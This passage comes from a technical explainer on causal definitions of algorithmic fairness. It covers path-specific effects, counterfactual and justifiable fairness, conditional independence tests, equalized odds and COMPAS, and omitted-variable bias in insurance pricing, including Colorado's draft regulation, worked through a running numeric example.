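| P3 = 0.5 + M | Counts each point of score at its causal effect on performance | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| P4 = 1.5 + (M − 2A) | Subtracts the average group difference from the score | −2 | 2 | 0 |
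| P5 = 1.5 | Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You can check a row by replacing M with 2a′ + U and A with a. For P4, this gives D(a, M(a′)) = 1.5 + 2a′ − 2a + U. Switching a from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 2, and switching a′ raises it by 2. If the score is an allowed variable and only the direct arrow is forbidden, P2, P3 and P5 pass, while P1 and P4 fail.

### Any set of paths

Most diagrams have more than one mediator, and a regulator may want to forbid some of the indirect paths and allow others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, use a college admissions diagram to show how this works. Race (A) affects a student's educational opportunities (E). Opportunities affect both academic preparation (M) and the score on an admissions test (T), and preparation affects the test score too. The committee sees only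 race and the test score when it makes its decision (D). Three paths lead from race to the decision:

- A → D
- A → E → T → D
- A → E → M → T → D

The committee might accept the path through preparation, because better-prepared students are better qualified. It might forbid A → E → T → D, which could reflect coaching for the test or cultural bias in the questions. To compute the effect along chosen paths, the analyst follows these steps:

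1. Put the variables in causal order, so that each comes after its causes.
2. Compute every variable with A at its baseline value.
3. Go through the variables again. For each arrow into a variable, pass on the switched value if the arrow continues a chosen path from A, and the baseline value otherwise.
4. Compare the two decisions.

For example, suppose that E = 10 + 4A, M = 2E and T = 3E + M for one applicant from group 0, and that the committee admits everyone who scores at least 60, regardless of race.

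| Variable | Baseline (A = 0) | A switched along A → E → T → D only | A switched along every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities, E | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Preparation, M | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Test score, T | 50 | 62 | 70 |
| Decision, D | reject | admit | admit |

In the middle column, preparation stays at 20 because the arrow from opportunities to preparation isn't on the chosen path. The test score uses the new opportunities and the old preparation, which gives 3 × 14 + 20 = 62. The committee rejects this applicant but would have accepted them if their race had been switched only along the forbidden path. Switching race only along the path through preparation would raise the score to 58, and the committee would still reject them.

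In the middle column, opportunities have two values at once, 14 for the test and 10 for preparation. No experiment that sets a student's opportunities to a single value could reproduce this, which is one reason we can't always estimate a path-specific effect from data.

Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a university could label the paths differently, for example by allowing the direct arrow to run an affirmative-action policy while forbidding the path through a biased test. They wrote this before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, but the calculation would work the same way.

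When all the equations are linear, the analyst can multiply the coefficients along each path and add up the results. The path A → E → T contributes 4 × 3 = 12 points to the test score, and A → E → M → T contributes 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, which together make up the difference of 20 between the baseline and the last column. This shortcut doesn't work for the admission decision, because its equation is non-linear. With the cut-off at 60, this applicant gets in with 12 extra points but not with 8.

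Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the method to a linear model with two mediators, M and L, where M also affects L. They forbid the direct arrow and every path through M, but allow the path A → L → Y. Writing b(A→Y) for the coefficient on the arrow from A to Y, the forbidden effect is

b(A→Y) + b(A→M) × b(M→Y) + b(A→M) × b(M→L) × b(L→Y).

The arrow from L to Y is part of the last term, although it is also part of the allowed path. It carries forbidden influence only because some reaches L through M. A regulator therefore has to label whole paths as fair or unfair, rather than individual arrows.

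All these calculations compare two values of A. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that such comparisons work best for categorical attributes such as sex or race. With a continuous attribute such as age, an analyst would have to justify comparing, say, 30 with 60 rather than 40 with 50.

### Definitions built on these effects

Researchers have turned path-specific effects into several different requirements, which vary mainly in the paths they forbid and the people they cover. Nabi and Shpitser use the average over the whole population. They define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths, and require that this effect lie between two bounds:

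ε_l ≤ path-specific effect ≤ ε_u

The bounds express how much discrimination a regulator will tolerate. Setting both to zero removes the average effect. In the running example, if only the direct arrow is forbidden and the regulator tolerates effects between −0.5 and 0.5, P1 fails with an effect of 1 and P4 fails with an effect of −2. Because the bounds apply to an average, opposite effects in different subgroups can cancel out, as *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) notes.

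Chiappa and Gillam apply the requirement to each person and call it path-specific counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the forbidden paths. Checking this means working out what is particular to that person, which takes three steps. For example, P1 predicts 1 + 3 = 4 for someone in group 1 with a score of 3.

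1. **Abduction.** Use the data to infer the person's noise term. Since M = 2A + U, this person has U = 3 − 2 = 1.
2. **Action.** Change A from 1 to 0 along the forbidden paths.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the decision again with the same noise term.

If only the direct arrow is forbidden, the score stays at 3 and the prediction falls to 3, so P1 is unfair to this person by one point. If every path is forbidden, the score and the prediction both fall to 1.

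Nilforoshan and colleagues define a version for groups of any size. Let Π be the set of forbidden paths and W a summary of what the decision-maker knows about each person. Their condition is

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W] for every value a′.

The left-hand term is the average decision when A changes to a′ along the paths in Π and keeps each person's actual value along the others. If W is the same for everybody, the condition applies to the whole population. If W is race, the share of each racial group that a college admits must stay the same when race changes along the forbidden paths. If W contains everything the college observes, the condition applies to each set of applicants with identical records.

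Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path is forbidden and W contains everything observed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed it before most of the path-specific versions appeared. With X for a person's other observed attributes, they require

P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

for every decision d and every alternative value a′. Both sides refer to the same people. The left side gives their decisions as things are, and the right side gives the decisions they would have received as members of another group.

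The simplest way to satisfy this is to use only variables that A doesn't affect. A predictor may also use a variable that A does affect, but only if the overall dependence on A disappears, which Kusner and colleagues say won't happen in general. P3 fails the test because it predicts 3.5 for the person with a score of 3 in group 1, but would have predicted 1.5 if that person had been in group 0.

Causal definitions of fairness have multiplied since then, and Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, review nineteen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, bring many of the older ones under a single formula. For a set of paths π and an observed fact o about the people concerned, they define the effect as

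P(D = d with a along π and a′ elsewhere | o) − P(D(a′) = d | o).

A predictor is fair if this effect is zero, or fair within a tolerance τ if its absolute value is at most τ. Different choices of π and o give different requirements:

| Requirement | People covered | Forbidden paths |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | everyone | all |
| No direct discrimination | everyone, or one group | A → D |
| No indirect discrimination | everyone, or one group | paths through attributes without a legal justification |
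| No individual direct discrimination | people with the same A and X | A → D |
| Counterfactual fairness | people with the same A and X | all |
| Equal counterfactual error rates | people with the same A and actual outcome Y | direct or indirect |

Wu and colleagues' notation can express indirect discrimination against a particular individual in one line. They say nobody had studied this before, probably because it is hard to define and compute.

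The effect for a large group is an average of the effects for the smaller groups within it. So if a predictor has no effect along π for each set of people with the same A and X, it has none for the population either. However, effects within these sets can remain even when the population effect is zero.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

The effects so far follow arrows that lead out of A. Two groups can also receive different decisions because of something that comes before group membership or merely accompanies it. Zhang and Bareinboim proposed a way to account for this in 2018, which Plečko and Bareinboim develop further. It splits the observed gap, E[D | A = 1] − E[D | A = 0], into three parts:

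- Direct: E[D(1, M(0)) | A = 0] − E[D(0) | A = 0]
- Indirect: E[D(1) | A = 0] − E[D(1, M(0)) | A = 0]
- Spurious: E[D(1) | A = 1] − E[D(1) | A = 0]

When we add these up, everything cancels except the average of D(1) in group 1 and the average of D(0) in group 0, which are the averages we observe.

The direct and indirect parts measure how decisions for people in group 0 would change if A changed. The spurious part measures the difference in decisions between the groups that would remain if A were set to 1 for everyone, along every path. Any such difference must come from confounders, such as birthplace in the example from *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

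Suppose a bank lends to 60% of applicants in cities and 40% of those in the countryside, and ignores religion. For historical reasons, 80% of one religious group live in cities, compared with 30% of another. The bank therefore lends to 56% of applicants in the more urban group and 46% in the other. Changing an applicant's religion wouldn't change where they live, so the direct and indirect parts are both zero and the entire 10-point gap is spurious.

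"Spurious" here means only that the protected attribute doesn't cause the difference. A regulator could still object to a bank that lends less in the places where a minority lives, and Plečko and Bareinboim count spurious effects among the possible sources of disparate impact. In the running example, the spurious part is zero because nothing affects A.

Counterfactual fairness leaves out the spurious part because it compares each person only with themselves. Kusner and colleagues argue that this needn't be a problem. If a variable that causes a protected attribute seems an objectionable basis for decisions, they say, it should be protected too. Someone who protects race, for example, should also protect the mother's race. This would deal with the bank that uses the religion of an applicant's parents, but it doesn't help when the common cause is a long history of settlement that no dataset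 records. Plečko and Bareinboim consider the requirement too strict for most real data. In one widely used dataset on defendants in Florida, race is associated with both age and sex, and the data don't include whatever explains these associations.

They propose the standard fairness model to make the split easier to use. The analyst sorts the variables into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome, but doesn't have to draw the arrows within each group. If there are no hidden confounders, those arrows don't affect the three parts of the split. *PopResume* (2026) uses this model to audit language models that screen résumés.

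### When opposite effects cancel

Counterfactual fairness is not the strictest requirement, even though it forbids every path, as P4 shows. P4 adds 1.5 to the earlier decision M − 2A, so it equals 1.5 + U in either group. Its total effect is therefore zero for each individual, and it passes counterfactual fairness.

Yet it has the largest direct effect of the five predictors, −2. If the score is an allowed variable, this is the kind of influence the regulator wanted to prevent.

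Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point with the example of a start-up. The company intends to pay people for performance, but the executive who sets salaries has an unconscious bias that adds one unit to every man's salary. Women perform one unit better than men on average, which earns them one unit more. The two effects cancel, so each employee earns what they would have earned as a member of the other sex. The company therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness even though it pays women less than men who perform equally well.

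They conclude that the total effect is the wrong measure for judging a single channel. A suitable measure has to be zero whenever the channel is absent, a property they call admissibility. The natural direct effect is admissible for the direct arrow, so a nonzero value proves that the arrow exists. The total effect isn't admissible, because it can differ from zero when all the influence passes through a mediator. The salary example also shows that a total effect of zero doesn't rule out influence through either channel. Even a natural direct effect of zero doesn't prove that the direct arrow is missing, since effects in different subgroups may cancel.

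This is a strong argument against using counterfactual fairness to check one channel, but it doesn't show that cancellation is always bad. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer would overcharge this group if it set prices by colour alone. A linear model fitted to both colour and race subtracts the influence of race on colour, leaving only the part that reflects aggressive driving.

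The insurer's formula has the same structure as P4. Race raises the predicted risk through car colour and lowers it by the same amount through the direct arrow. Here the cancellation seems fair, because a racial group's taste for red cars is no reason to charge its members more. In the start-up, women's better performance is a good reason to pay them more, so cancelling the effect on their pay is unfair. Likewise, P4 penalises group 1 for a real advantage if the score is an allowed variable, and corrects a biased score if it isn't.

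Effects along forbidden paths can also cancel each other. In Chiappa and Gillam's formula, a negative direct effect could offset the positive terms for the two paths through M, making the total forbidden effect zero even though all three paths were active. A regulator who forbids several paths for different reasons should therefore ask for the effect along each path as well as the sum.

Finally, P4 cancels exactly for each person only because the running example keeps each person's noise term U the same in both groups, so someone who scores one point above the average in group 0 would also score one point above the average in group 1. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped propose counterfactual fairness, stresses that no experiment can confirm such an assumption, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

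Suppose instead that the noise is symmetric around zero and that its sign reverses in group 1, so that M = U in group 0 and M = 2 − U in group 1. The data would look the same, and P4 would still have a total effect of zero on average. But the person with U = 1 would receive a prediction of 2.5 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, so P4 would fail counterfactual fairness while still satisfying demographic parity. Silva uses a similar construction to refute a published claim that the two requirements are equivalent.

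## The conditional independence that a channel restriction requires

Path-specific effects are counterfactual, whereas conditional independence concerns only frequencies. If a restriction on paths implies a particular conditional independence, an auditor can look for violations of it in ordinary records, and a designer can build it into a predictor. The right independence depends on which channels are allowed, and finding it in the data does not prove that the restriction holds.

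### From a path restriction to an independence

Suppose that A may influence D only through the mediator M. In structural equations, this means that A is missing from the equation for D:

M = f_M(A, U_M), D = f_D(M, U_D).

The independence D ⟂ A | M then follows in three steps:

1. Take the people in group a whose mediator has the value m. Their decisions are f_D(m, U_D).
2. Among these people, A and U_M can't vary freely, because together they have to produce m. But U_D is independent of both, so it has the same distribution here as in the whole population.
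3. The probability of a decision d is therefore P(f_D(m, U_D) = d). This expression contains m but not a, so it is the same in every group.

M can also stand for a set of mediators, as long as every directed path from A to D passes through at least one of them. The second step is the fragile one, and it needs several conditions:

- M and D have no common cause that the analyst leaves out. Otherwise U_M and U_D are related, and people who reach the same m from different groups may also differ in U_D.
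- A and D have no such common cause either. Baer and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers' personalities affect both their religion and their traffic tickets. Premiums based on tickets then vary with religion, although religion causes no tickets.
- The analyst has the same M that the decision-maker used. In the running example, let D = M, but give the auditor a copy of the score with an added error of variance 1. If all the noise is normal, people in group 1 receive decisions 1 point higher than people in group 0 with the same copied score.
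- People enter the dataset regardless of the decision. If rejected men disappeared from the records more often than rejected women, the recorded admission rates would differ even in a department that ignored sex.

The inference from the independence back to the restriction is weaker. Bhadane and colleagues rank three requirements for the Berkeley diagram without hidden common causes. The strictest is that no arrow runs from sex to the decision. A weaker one is that admission rates stay the same when an intervention changes sex and holds department fixed. The weakest is that the recorded admission rates within each department are equal for men and women.

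The two weaker requirements coincide only if both sexes apply to every department, a condition called positivity. Some of the departments that Bickel and colleagues set aside had no women applicants. Such a department satisfies the independence regardless of how it would have treated a woman's application. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that all three requirements allow the same distributions of sex, department and decision, so no test on those three variables can distinguish them.

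### A hidden common cause

Kruskal's objection showed that the independence can fail without any direct influence if M and D share an unrecorded cause. Salimi and colleagues describe an invented college that admits every qualified applicant and rejects everyone else. Half of the applicants of each sex are qualified. Suppose its two departments are physics and history, and 100 women and 100 men apply.

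| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| History | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 90 (44.4%) |
| Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Both departments appear to discriminate against women, but neither considers sex. Qualifications affect who gets in, and they also affect where people apply, in different ways for men and women. The few men who apply to physics are all qualified, while a fifth of the women who apply there are not. If the college assigned applicants to departments at random, each department would admit half of its men and half of its women. An auditor who recorded qualifications could also compare equally qualified men and women within a department, and would find no difference in their admission rates.

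The comparison can be misleading, as the running example shows. Suppose an interviewer who doesn't know an applicant's group judges the applicant's U accurately and adds it to the score, so that D = M + U. Because U = M − 2A, applicants in group 1 have a U that is 2 points lower than that of others with the same score, so they receive decisions 2 points lower. A rule that openly penalises group 1, D = 2M − 2A, would give the same decisions.

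### When the mediator is forbidden too

If the score M is objectionable, perhaps because its questions favour group 1, then every path from A to D is forbidden. The required independence is then D ⟂ A, with no conditioning. The table shows which of the two requirements each of the five predictors meets.

| Predictor | Average gap, group 1 minus group 0 | Independent of A? | Gap at equal scores | Independent of A given M? |
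|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 = A + M | 3 | no | 1 | no |
| P2 = 0.25 + 1.25M | 2.5 | no | 0 | yes |
| P3 = 0.5 + M | 2 | no | 0 | yes |
| P4 = 1.5 + (M − 2A) | 0 | yes | −2 | no |
| P5 = 1.5 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |

P4 passes if the score is forbidden and fails if it is allowed, while P2 and P3 do the opposite. Only P5 passes both tests, and it ignores all information about the person. More generally, a linear predictor c + bM + kA passes both tests only if it is a constant. Its gap is k at equal scores and 2b + k overall, and both are zero only if b and k are zero.

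A designer therefore can't impose both independences to be safe and still have a useful linear rule. The table also shows that conditional independence doesn't distinguish P2 from P3, although P2 gives more weight to the score.

### Independence by accident

An independence can also hold while a forbidden path is active. In the coin-toss example from Bhadane and colleagues, the random toss hid a direct influence of sex. Two forbidden paths can also hide each other. Add to the running example the number of years an applicant has been out of work, X = A + W, where W is independent noise. An employer deducts one point for each year out of work and gives group 1 a bonus of one point:

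D = M + A − X = M − W.

The score is an allowed channel, but the bonus and the years out of work are not. At equal scores, decisions have the same distribution in both groups, so D ⟂ A | M holds. But one forbidden path raises the decisions for group 1 by a point and the other lowers them by a point.

A learning algorithm can produce such a cancellation without anyone intending it. If the algorithm must satisfy D ⟂ A | M and is allowed to use both A and X, and if W helps predict performance, this combination is an obvious solution.

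A stronger independence condition detects the problem. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, consider a college where sex affects applicants' hobbies and their choice of department, and only department is an allowed channel. They require admission to be independent of sex and hobbies jointly, given department. For the employer, this condition is D ⟂ (A, X) | M, which fails because D depends on X − A.

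However, the stronger condition forbids any use of information in X beyond what M already contains, even information unrelated to A.

### Two diagrams with one distribution

Switching to a better statistic would not fix these failures in general. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can always determine whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if the analyst already knows which variables are allowed. An observational criterion is anything an analyst can compute from the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features, the outcome and the prediction.

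The proof uses two diagrams that produce exactly the same data. The variables are interpreted using a setting from Baer and colleagues, in which an advertiser wants to show job advertisements to programmers. A is sex, coded as 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 for programmers and −1 for everyone else. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

| Variable | Training diagram | Browsing diagram |
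|---|---|---|
| M | normal with variance 1, centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and otherwise on A − 1 | A + X |
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2M), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
| X | M − A | Y plus normal noise with variance 1 |
| D | M | A + X |

In the training diagram, sex affects how much training in computing people have (M), and training affects whether they become programmers. In the browsing diagram, sex directly affects who becomes a programmer, and X is a trace of this in people's browsing history. M is just a column somebody made by adding sex to X.

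We can check that the data match for people with A = 1. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the browsing diagram makes about 88% of them programmers, with X centred on 1, and leaves the rest with X centred on −1. Adding A gives values of M centred on 2 for the programmers and on 0 for the rest, as in the training diagram.

The two diagrams also give the same probability of being a programmer, σ(2M). In the browsing diagram, the log-odds start at 2A and browsing adds 2X, for a total of 2(A + X) = 2M. In both diagrams, a score equal to M therefore ranks people as accurately as possible.

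Suppose M is an allowed variable. In the training diagram, sex reaches the prediction only through M, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the browsing diagram, the predictor uses sex and browsing, and neither A → D nor A → Y → X → D passes through M. The prediction equals M for every person, but M has no effect on it.

The proof depends on a failure of faithfulness. The training diagram implies Y ⟂ A | M, and the browsing diagram implies X ⟂ A | Y. The shared data satisfy both, so under either diagram one of them holds only by numerical accident. Under faithfulness, the independences in the data would rule out both diagrams and, more generally, narrow the candidates to diagrams that imply the same independences. The theorem therefore does not rule out success under additional assumptions, but faithfulness is a poor assumption for tuned predictors.

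An auditor who can read the program has an advantage over one who sees only data, because the code shows whether the predictor uses M or adds A and X. But the causal rule's reliance on this distinction is also a weakness. If the designer in the browsing diagram saved the sum as M and then had the predictor use M, every path would pass through an allowed variable, so the verdict would change even though the predictions would not. The employer exploited the same weakness with the "suitability score", and fixing it requires examining how M is produced.

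### Justifiable fairness

Salimi and colleagues propose a definition that uses interventions on whole groups and avoids counterfactuals about individuals. Let K be any set of recorded variables other than A and D. A decision rule is K-fair if switching A makes no difference once an intervention has fixed K:

P(D = d | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(D = d | do(A = 1), do(K = k)) for all d and k.

Fixing other variables matters because an overall comparison can miss discrimination. In one example, one department admits only qualified men and another admits only qualified women. Half of each sex are qualified, and half of each sex apply to each department. Changing everyone from male to female leaves the overall admission rate at 25%. But if an intervention sends everyone to the first department, the same change lowers the rate from 50% to zero.

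A rule is **justifiably fair** if it is K-fair for every K that contains all the allowed variables. If no variable is allowed, the rule must be K-fair for every set K, a requirement that Salimi and colleagues call interventional fairness. Makhlouf and colleagues note that justifiable fairness typically coincides with the absence of unresolved discrimination.

The words "every K" are needed to rule out the employer who gives group 1 a bonus and deducts points for years out of work. If only the score is fixed, at m, the decision is m − W in both groups, and the employer's rule passes. If years out of work are also fixed, at x, the decision is m + A − x, which changes by one point when A switches, so the rule fails.

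The definition still can't detect an influence hidden by an unrecorded variable. Salimi and colleagues give a coin-toss example much like the one from Bhadane and colleagues. The rule passes if the toss isn't recorded but fails once it is, because K can then include the toss.

#### The path condition

A rule is justifiably fair if every directed path from A to D contains an allowed variable. An intervention on K removes all arrows into the variables in K. Since K contains every allowed variable, the intervention cuts every path from A to D, so changing A can no longer affect the decision.

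The converse requires faithfulness. If some path avoids all the allowed variables, fixing every variable that isn't on it leaves only that path. Faithfulness then guarantees that the path affects the distribution of decisions.

#### A condition on the training data

The path condition is of little use to a designer who doesn't know the paths. Salimi and colleagues therefore prove a version that refers only to the training data. They call a classifier reasonable if it closely reproduces the frequencies of the outcome it was trained to predict:

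P(D = 1 | inputs) ≈ P(Y = 1 | inputs).

Any reasonable classifier is justifiably fair if the training data satisfy

Y ⟂ (other inputs) | (allowed inputs),

where the other inputs include A if the classifier reads it. Once the classifier knows the allowed inputs, the others contain no further information about Y, so it has nothing to learn from them. Its decisions then depend only on allowed variables, which satisfies the path condition. A stricter version covers every disallowed variable in the dataset, and some algorithms alter training data to enforce it.

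In the running example, where the score is an allowed channel, the condition fails for a predictor that uses both A and M. Among people with the same score, those in group 1 perform one point better than those in group 0, and a predictor that fits the data well will reproduce this difference, as P1 does. Training on the score alone gives P2, which satisfies the condition automatically.

A training method that distorts the fit can produce a predictor with a forbidden direct effect even from a sound dataset. Suppose performance is Y = M + V, with no direct effect of group, so the condition holds for both inputs. Given enough data, ordinary regression would give A a weight of zero. But ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, would shift some of the weight from M to A because the two are correlated.

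The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. The college that admits all qualified applicants is justifiably fair, because changing an applicant's sex while holding department fixed never changes the result. Yet in its records, admission is not independent of sex given department. A designer who enforced that independence would change decisions that were already fair.

### Working from a list of allowed variables

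Salimi and colleagues' guarantee of justifiable fairness assumes that some causal diagram underlies the data, that the data satisfy every independence the diagram implies, and that the dataset contains all the relevant variables. Nobody has to draw the diagram, but these assumptions must still hold. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore understate what a designer assumes when they write that justifiable fairness requires only the ability to tell admissible variables from inadmissible ones.

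Later methods often assume more. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, likewise work without a known diagram, but they assume faithfulness. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) expresses the independence as zero conditional mutual information and treats this as enough for causal fairness. Zero conditional mutual information means that among people with the same values of the allowed variables, knowing A tells us nothing about D. Inferring causal fairness from this requires an assumption that rules out accidental independence, because the employer's bonus and deduction also produce zero conditional mutual information given the score.

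The list of allowed variables can be wrong or incomplete. Under Salimi and colleagues' scheme, any variable not marked as allowed is disallowed. In the lending example from *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, the type and duration of a loan are allowed because they reflect the borrower's preferences. Age, zip code, income and education belong to neither category.

In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) explain why a zip code is hard to classify as allowed or disallowed. It correlates with race, but it may also identify a town whose only large factory is about to close, which is a risk to repayment that a borrower's current wealth doesn't show. Disallowing the zip code discards this information, while allowing it lets race influence the decision.

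Sometimes the legitimate variable isn't in the dataset. In another of their examples, a university awards scholarships partly on test scores, which wealthier students can raise through coaching and repeated attempts. A high score from a poor student may indicate resilience, which predicts academic success but isn't recorded. If the university disallows test scores, it also loses this information about resilience.

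Zheng and colleagues respond by adding a hidden variable to the model, assuming it is independent of the protected attribute, and estimating it from the data. The method may recover useful information, but an analyst can't check directly that the estimated variable represents resilience, or that resilience is unrelated to family wealth.

### Equalized odds and the recorded outcome

Equalized odds, D ⟂ A | Y, in effect treats the actual outcome Y as the only allowed variable.

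This works well when the inputs are effects of the outcome. In Baer and colleagues' advertising example, sex affects who becomes a programmer, but male and female programmers are equally likely to visit Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A prediction based on those visits satisfies equalized odds, while one based on Pinterest visits does not, because in this model Pinterest visits reveal only sex.

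Most predictors, however, use inputs that come before the outcome Y, so Y can't block the path from A to D. Y is also a common effect of A and the inputs, so holding it fixed creates new dependence between them. In the running example, V is the part of performance unrelated to group or score. If V could be measured, predicting from it alone would violate equalized odds even though V is independent of group. This is because, with normal noise, people in group 1 have a V that is on average 1.5 points lower than that of equally successful people in group 0.

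With the same noise, a linear predictor that uses the score can satisfy equalized odds only if it is a multiple of M − 0.5A, plus a constant. It has to deduct half a point from the scores of group 1 members, even though they perform one point better than group 0 members with the same score. Baer and colleagues derive a similar rule for loans. When credit ratings vary more in one group than in another, their rule also has to add random noise to some people's predictions. They conclude that the criterion is unhelpful in most cases, which seems right for predictions about the future.

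Kilbertus and colleagues' theorem applies here as well. In both of their diagrams, the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds is D = X. If Y is the allowed variable, this predictor passes in the browsing diagram, where the only path from A to D is A → Y → X → D, but fails in the training diagram, where A → X → D and A → M → X → D both avoid Y. This time the predictor uses the same input in both diagrams, so an auditor couldn't determine which one is correct even by reading the program's code.

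Another problem arises if the recorded outcome isn't the one that matters. Suppose the advertiser records only who clicks on the advertisement, not who is a programmer. Baer and colleagues point out that holding clicks fixed no longer blocks the path from sex through occupation to browsing. The same prediction, based on Stack Exchange visits, then fails equalized odds.

The opposite error is more worrying. In the earlier criminal records example, both groups offended at the same rate, but courts convicted offenders in group 1 twice as often. A tool that predicted convictions perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, because its predictions would equal the recorded outcome, yet it would flag twice as large a share of group 1 as of the other group. Unequal enforcement would influence the prediction through Y, which the criterion treats as an allowed channel.

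This difficulty arises in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica examined more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Salimi and colleagues report that the tool labelled as high-risk 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of the white ones. It labelled as low-risk 28.0% of the Black defendants who did reoffend and 47.7% of the white ones. These rates violate equalized odds, but the data on reoffending came from later arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, equal error rates wouldn't show that the tool was fair, and unequal rates are hard to interpret.

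*Capuchin*, by Salimi and colleagues, instead treats prior convictions and charge severity as allowed variables. Among defendants matched on both, the odds ratio between the races was 0.7 to 0.9 for recorded reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for the COMPAS score, where 1 would mean no difference. The allowed variables therefore accounted for most of the racial difference in recorded reoffending but much less of the difference in scores. This is stronger evidence against the tool than the error rates alone, although prior convictions also depend on whom the police arrested in the past.

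## How much influence an allowed channel may carry

Conditional independence limits which variables a decision may depend on, but not how heavily. In the running example, P2 = 0.25 + 1.25M and P3 = 0.5 + M both ignore the group and satisfy D ⟂ A | M, yet the predicted gap between the groups is larger under P2. So a regulator who allows the score must still decide how much weight it may have.

### What happens when a model leaves out the attribute

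P2 is the straight line that best predicts Y from M alone. Its slope is the covariance of M and Y divided by the variance of M:

- A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25.
- M = 2A + U has variance 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2.
- The covariance of A and M is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.
- Y = A + M + V, so the covariance of M and Y is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

The slope is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. The averages of M and Y are 1 and 1.5, so the intercept is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25.

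Statisticians call the extra 0.25 omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the coefficients on correlated variables absorb part of its effect:

coefficient without A = coefficient with A + (direct effect of A on Y) × (slope of A on M) = 1 + 1 × 0.25.

P2 therefore treats the score both as a cause of performance and as evidence of group membership.

P2 predicts a gap of 2.5 points. Two of those points match the real effect that passes through the score, which is the gap that P3 predicts. The other half-point is half of the forbidden direct effect, which still reaches P2's predictions through the allowed channel.

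*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) calls a price based on all the information, like P1, the best-estimate price. It calls a price that simply drops the protected attribute, like P2, the unawareness price. The paper concludes that dropping the attribute doesn't solve the problem, because the model can infer it from the other variables.

The proposed remedy is a "discrimination-free" price. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), this price comes from a model fitted with the protected attribute included. The insurer averages each customer's price from that model over a fixed distribution of the attribute. In the running example, P1 predicts M for group 0 and M + 1 for group 1. Averaging the two with equal weights gives M + 0.5, which is P3.

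The unawareness price averages the same two predictions, but weights each by the probability that a customer with that score belongs to that group. A customer with a high score gets a prediction close to group 1's. To avoid this, the insurer needs data on the attribute when it fits the model, even though the final price does not depend on the customer's attribute.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses simulated data in which gender and smoking are correlated. The premium that left out gender still discriminated indirectly, because smoking status carried information about gender. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) found that removing race from a pricing model narrowed the gap in average premiums between racial groups but didn't close it. A remaining gap doesn't prove misuse, because P3 also leaves one, and all of it comes from the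 legitimate effect of the score.

### The coefficient-shift test in insurance regulation

Auditors can look for omitted-variable bias by fitting a regression with and without the protected attribute. In the running example, the coefficient on the score falls from 1.25 to 1 when the attribute is added, a shift of 20%. Huang and Hooker flag a variable as a proxy if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10%, a threshold they describe as a judgement. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race or neighbourhood income.

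Colorado proposed a stricter version for life insurers in September 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft itself, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, sets out these steps:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from their name and address.
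2. It checks whether approval rates or premiums differ significantly between racial groups.
3. If approval rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, or premiums by at least 5% of the average, it fits two regressions, one with estimated race and one without.
4. It compares the coefficients on external data such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership. If a coefficient differs at all, the draft classes the variable as unfairly discriminatory and requires the insurer to fix the problem.

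The last step sets no minimum for how much a coefficient must shift, and in real data almost every coefficient shifts a little when a variable is added to a regression. Huang and Hooker still described the regulation as a draft in May 2026. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that Colorado has extended a separate rule, on how insurers govern their use of such data, to car and health insurers.

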